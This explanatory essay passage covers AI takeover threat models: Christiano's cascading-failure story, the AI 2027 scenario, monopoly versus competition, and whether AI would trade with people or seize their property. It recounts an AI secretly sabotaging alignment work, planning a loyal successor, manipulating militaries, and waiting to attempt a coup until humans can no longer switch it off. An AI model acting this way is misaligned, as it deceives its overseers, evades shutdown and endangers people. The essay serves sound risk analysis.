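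In Christiano's story, influence-seeking AI systems behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few to fail, and the failures spread. Rivalry between states could cause the first failures, but so could an earthquake. Before then, competition might even reduce the risk, since Christiano thinks influence-seekers tend to take over a system unless something competes with them or suppresses them. He adds that if AI improves fast enough, the same problems could occur inside a single lab before the technology spreads.

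### AI 2027

Rivalry matters much more in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. OpenBrain, an American company, relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. In training, OpenBrain rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. The system comes to treat honesty as an annoying constraint and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

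OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some alignment work, which suggests that it has been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve it and return to an older model. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, a Chinese developer, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

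China later becomes frightened and offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The American and Chinese AI systems then each persuade their own side's military that the other side is building terrible weapons. Once both countries are full of robots and drones, the systems agree on a joint successor that serves their own goals. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

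In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a decision that two of its ten members could have reversed. The company shuts down Agent-4 after researchers question isolated copies of it and the copies contradict one another. Its replacement reasons in plain English that people can read, but it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. With this large alignment tax, a month of Agent-4's work would take three and a half months, and a two-month lead could soon disappear.

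Competition therefore explains why the AI systems get an army, and partly explains why the committee overrides the warnings. OpenBrain's leaders are also too easily convinced that a few quick fixes have worked. Competition doesn't explain why Agent-4 has the wrong goals. The scenario shows how these steps could fit together, but not how likely they are.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, later wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that press coverage of its revised forecasts contained substantial errors. The group's timelines have since shortened again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated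 coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they don't predict whether anyone will choose to slow down.

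The scenario has been less accurate about China. In it, the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to computing power by mid-2026, but the August update reported no sign of this. Rivals inside the United States may matter more. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the scenario to give OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. However, the real pauses of 2026 suggest that companies may respond to a warning more carefully than OpenBrain does, at least when the delay lasts only weeks.

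### Whether a single project would be more careful

If a rival two months behind can decide the committee's vote, a monopolist or a single state project should be more careful, because it could spend a year on tests without being overtaken. Carlsmith thinks that, with current knowledge, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and a developer without rivals would not have that justification.

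A single project would also keep everyone's safety from depending on the least careful of several developers. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 23%. One project with the same 5% risk would be much safer. But if having no rivals made that project complacent and raised its risk above 23%, having five developers would be safer.

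One of several reasons to expect complacency is that the people in charge might want the benefits soon for their own sake. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of a takeover by two percentage points, and an 80-year-old leader believes the AI would quickly cure old age. At that age the chance of dying within a year is roughly 5%, so the leader may prefer not to wait. A 30-year-old, whose chance is well under 1%, would have good reason to wait. Carlsmith thinks even entirely selfish people would probably benefit from a delay of at least a few years, but a leader who underestimates the danger would disagree.

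A monopolist could also misread the warnings. Carlsmith gives three reasons why early accidents might not lead to adequate precautions:

- People may recognise the problem without being able to solve it, or may solve only the visible part. Punishing a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.
- More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so accidents could become rarer while the danger grows.
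- Some developers may carry on because they expect less harm or want the rewards more.

Only the last of these gets much worse with more developers. A monopolist might even be more vulnerable to the other two, because no competing researchers could find what its own had missed.

State monopolies have been careless with dangerous technology before. The Soviet nuclear power industry had no commercial rivals forcing it to cut corners. Yet its officials knew before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 that the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them, and they neither corrected the design in time nor warned the operators properly. Secrecy and the wish to avoid embarrassment were enough to cause this negligence. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Soviet Union was competing with the West.

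Nobody has yet had a monopoly on advanced AI, so the evidence is limited to such comparisons. A single project would probably be under less pressure to hurry, but it would need outside inspectors and some authority able to stop it. It would also concentrate power. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of AI, but that control belongs to one small committee. Carlsmith believes that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone. He thinks that ideally no single government or international project would be able to either, though he is less sure this is feasible.

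AI development could be slowed without a monopoly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. This would take strong agreements, since each added participant is another that could break the rules.

### Whether AI would trade with people instead

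Some people find it reassuring that even a very powerful AI could gain by trading with us. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which is why it made sense for the person in the earlier example to plan events while the AI wrote code. They assume that people will still take part in the economy and that AI systems will respect what people own.

Suppose a robot can make 1,000 components or carry out 1,000 inspections in a day, while a person can make one component or carry out ten inspections. If one component trades for five inspections, the person can get two components a day by doing inspections, twice what they could make alone. The AI that runs the robot gives up two components for ten inspections, instead of the ten components it would give up by having the robot do them.

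The person may still not earn enough to live on. As with planning events, the AI won't pay more than it would cost to do the work itself, which here is ten components a day. If a day's food and shelter cost 20 components, the person will starve despite having a comparative advantage. Competition between AI buyers would raise the wage, but not to 20. A single buyer could pay barely more than the one component a day the person could make alone, and several buyers would bid this up towards ten.

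Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. They could pull as much as ever, but tractors and lorries had made most of that work worth less than the animals' feed.

Unlike horses, people own property. If the person in the example owned land on which robots could produce an extra 500 components a day, they could rent it out for nearly that much and live comfortably without working. But the AI could save that rent by taking the land. Seizing it pays if

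R > T + C

where R is the value of the property to the AI, T is the gain from trade that it would lose, and C is the cost of seizing the property, including the risk of failure. Here R is 500 components a day. T is at most nine, because the AI saves ten components on the inspections and has to pay at least one. Unless C is more than 491, the AI does better by taking the land. Past trade is no guarantee either. American settlers had traded with the Cherokee for generations before the US Army drove most of them off their land in 1838.

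People can usually deal safely with strangers because the strangers have selfish reasons to behave well. Carlsmith gives the example of hiring Bob, a contractor who cares only about his own income. Bob does the work because he is paid, has no access to his client's bank account and would risk punishment if he stole. If he were much better at hacking or avoiding detection, these protections might fail, even though he could still earn money honestly. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on selfish reasons to keep AI systems nice when those systems are much more powerful than people.

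AI systems might respect people's property to keep their own property safe from one another, but they could instead agree to protect only each other's. If they controlled the government, they could also tax people's land away without breaking any law. An AI police force loyal to people would make seizure much harder, but people's safety would then depend on alignment, and trade would add little protection.

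Trade protects people most early on, while AI still needs their mines, ports and power stations. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy at first grows much faster by buying supplies from the human one. Later it makes almost everything it needs, and some of the few people who still trade with it collect old equipment to sell as scrap. Over the same period, attacking people becomes less risky for the AI. Agent-4's successor initially doesn't attempt a coup because people have nuclear weapons and could still switch it off. By the time people have little left to sell, they can no longer do much to defend what they own.
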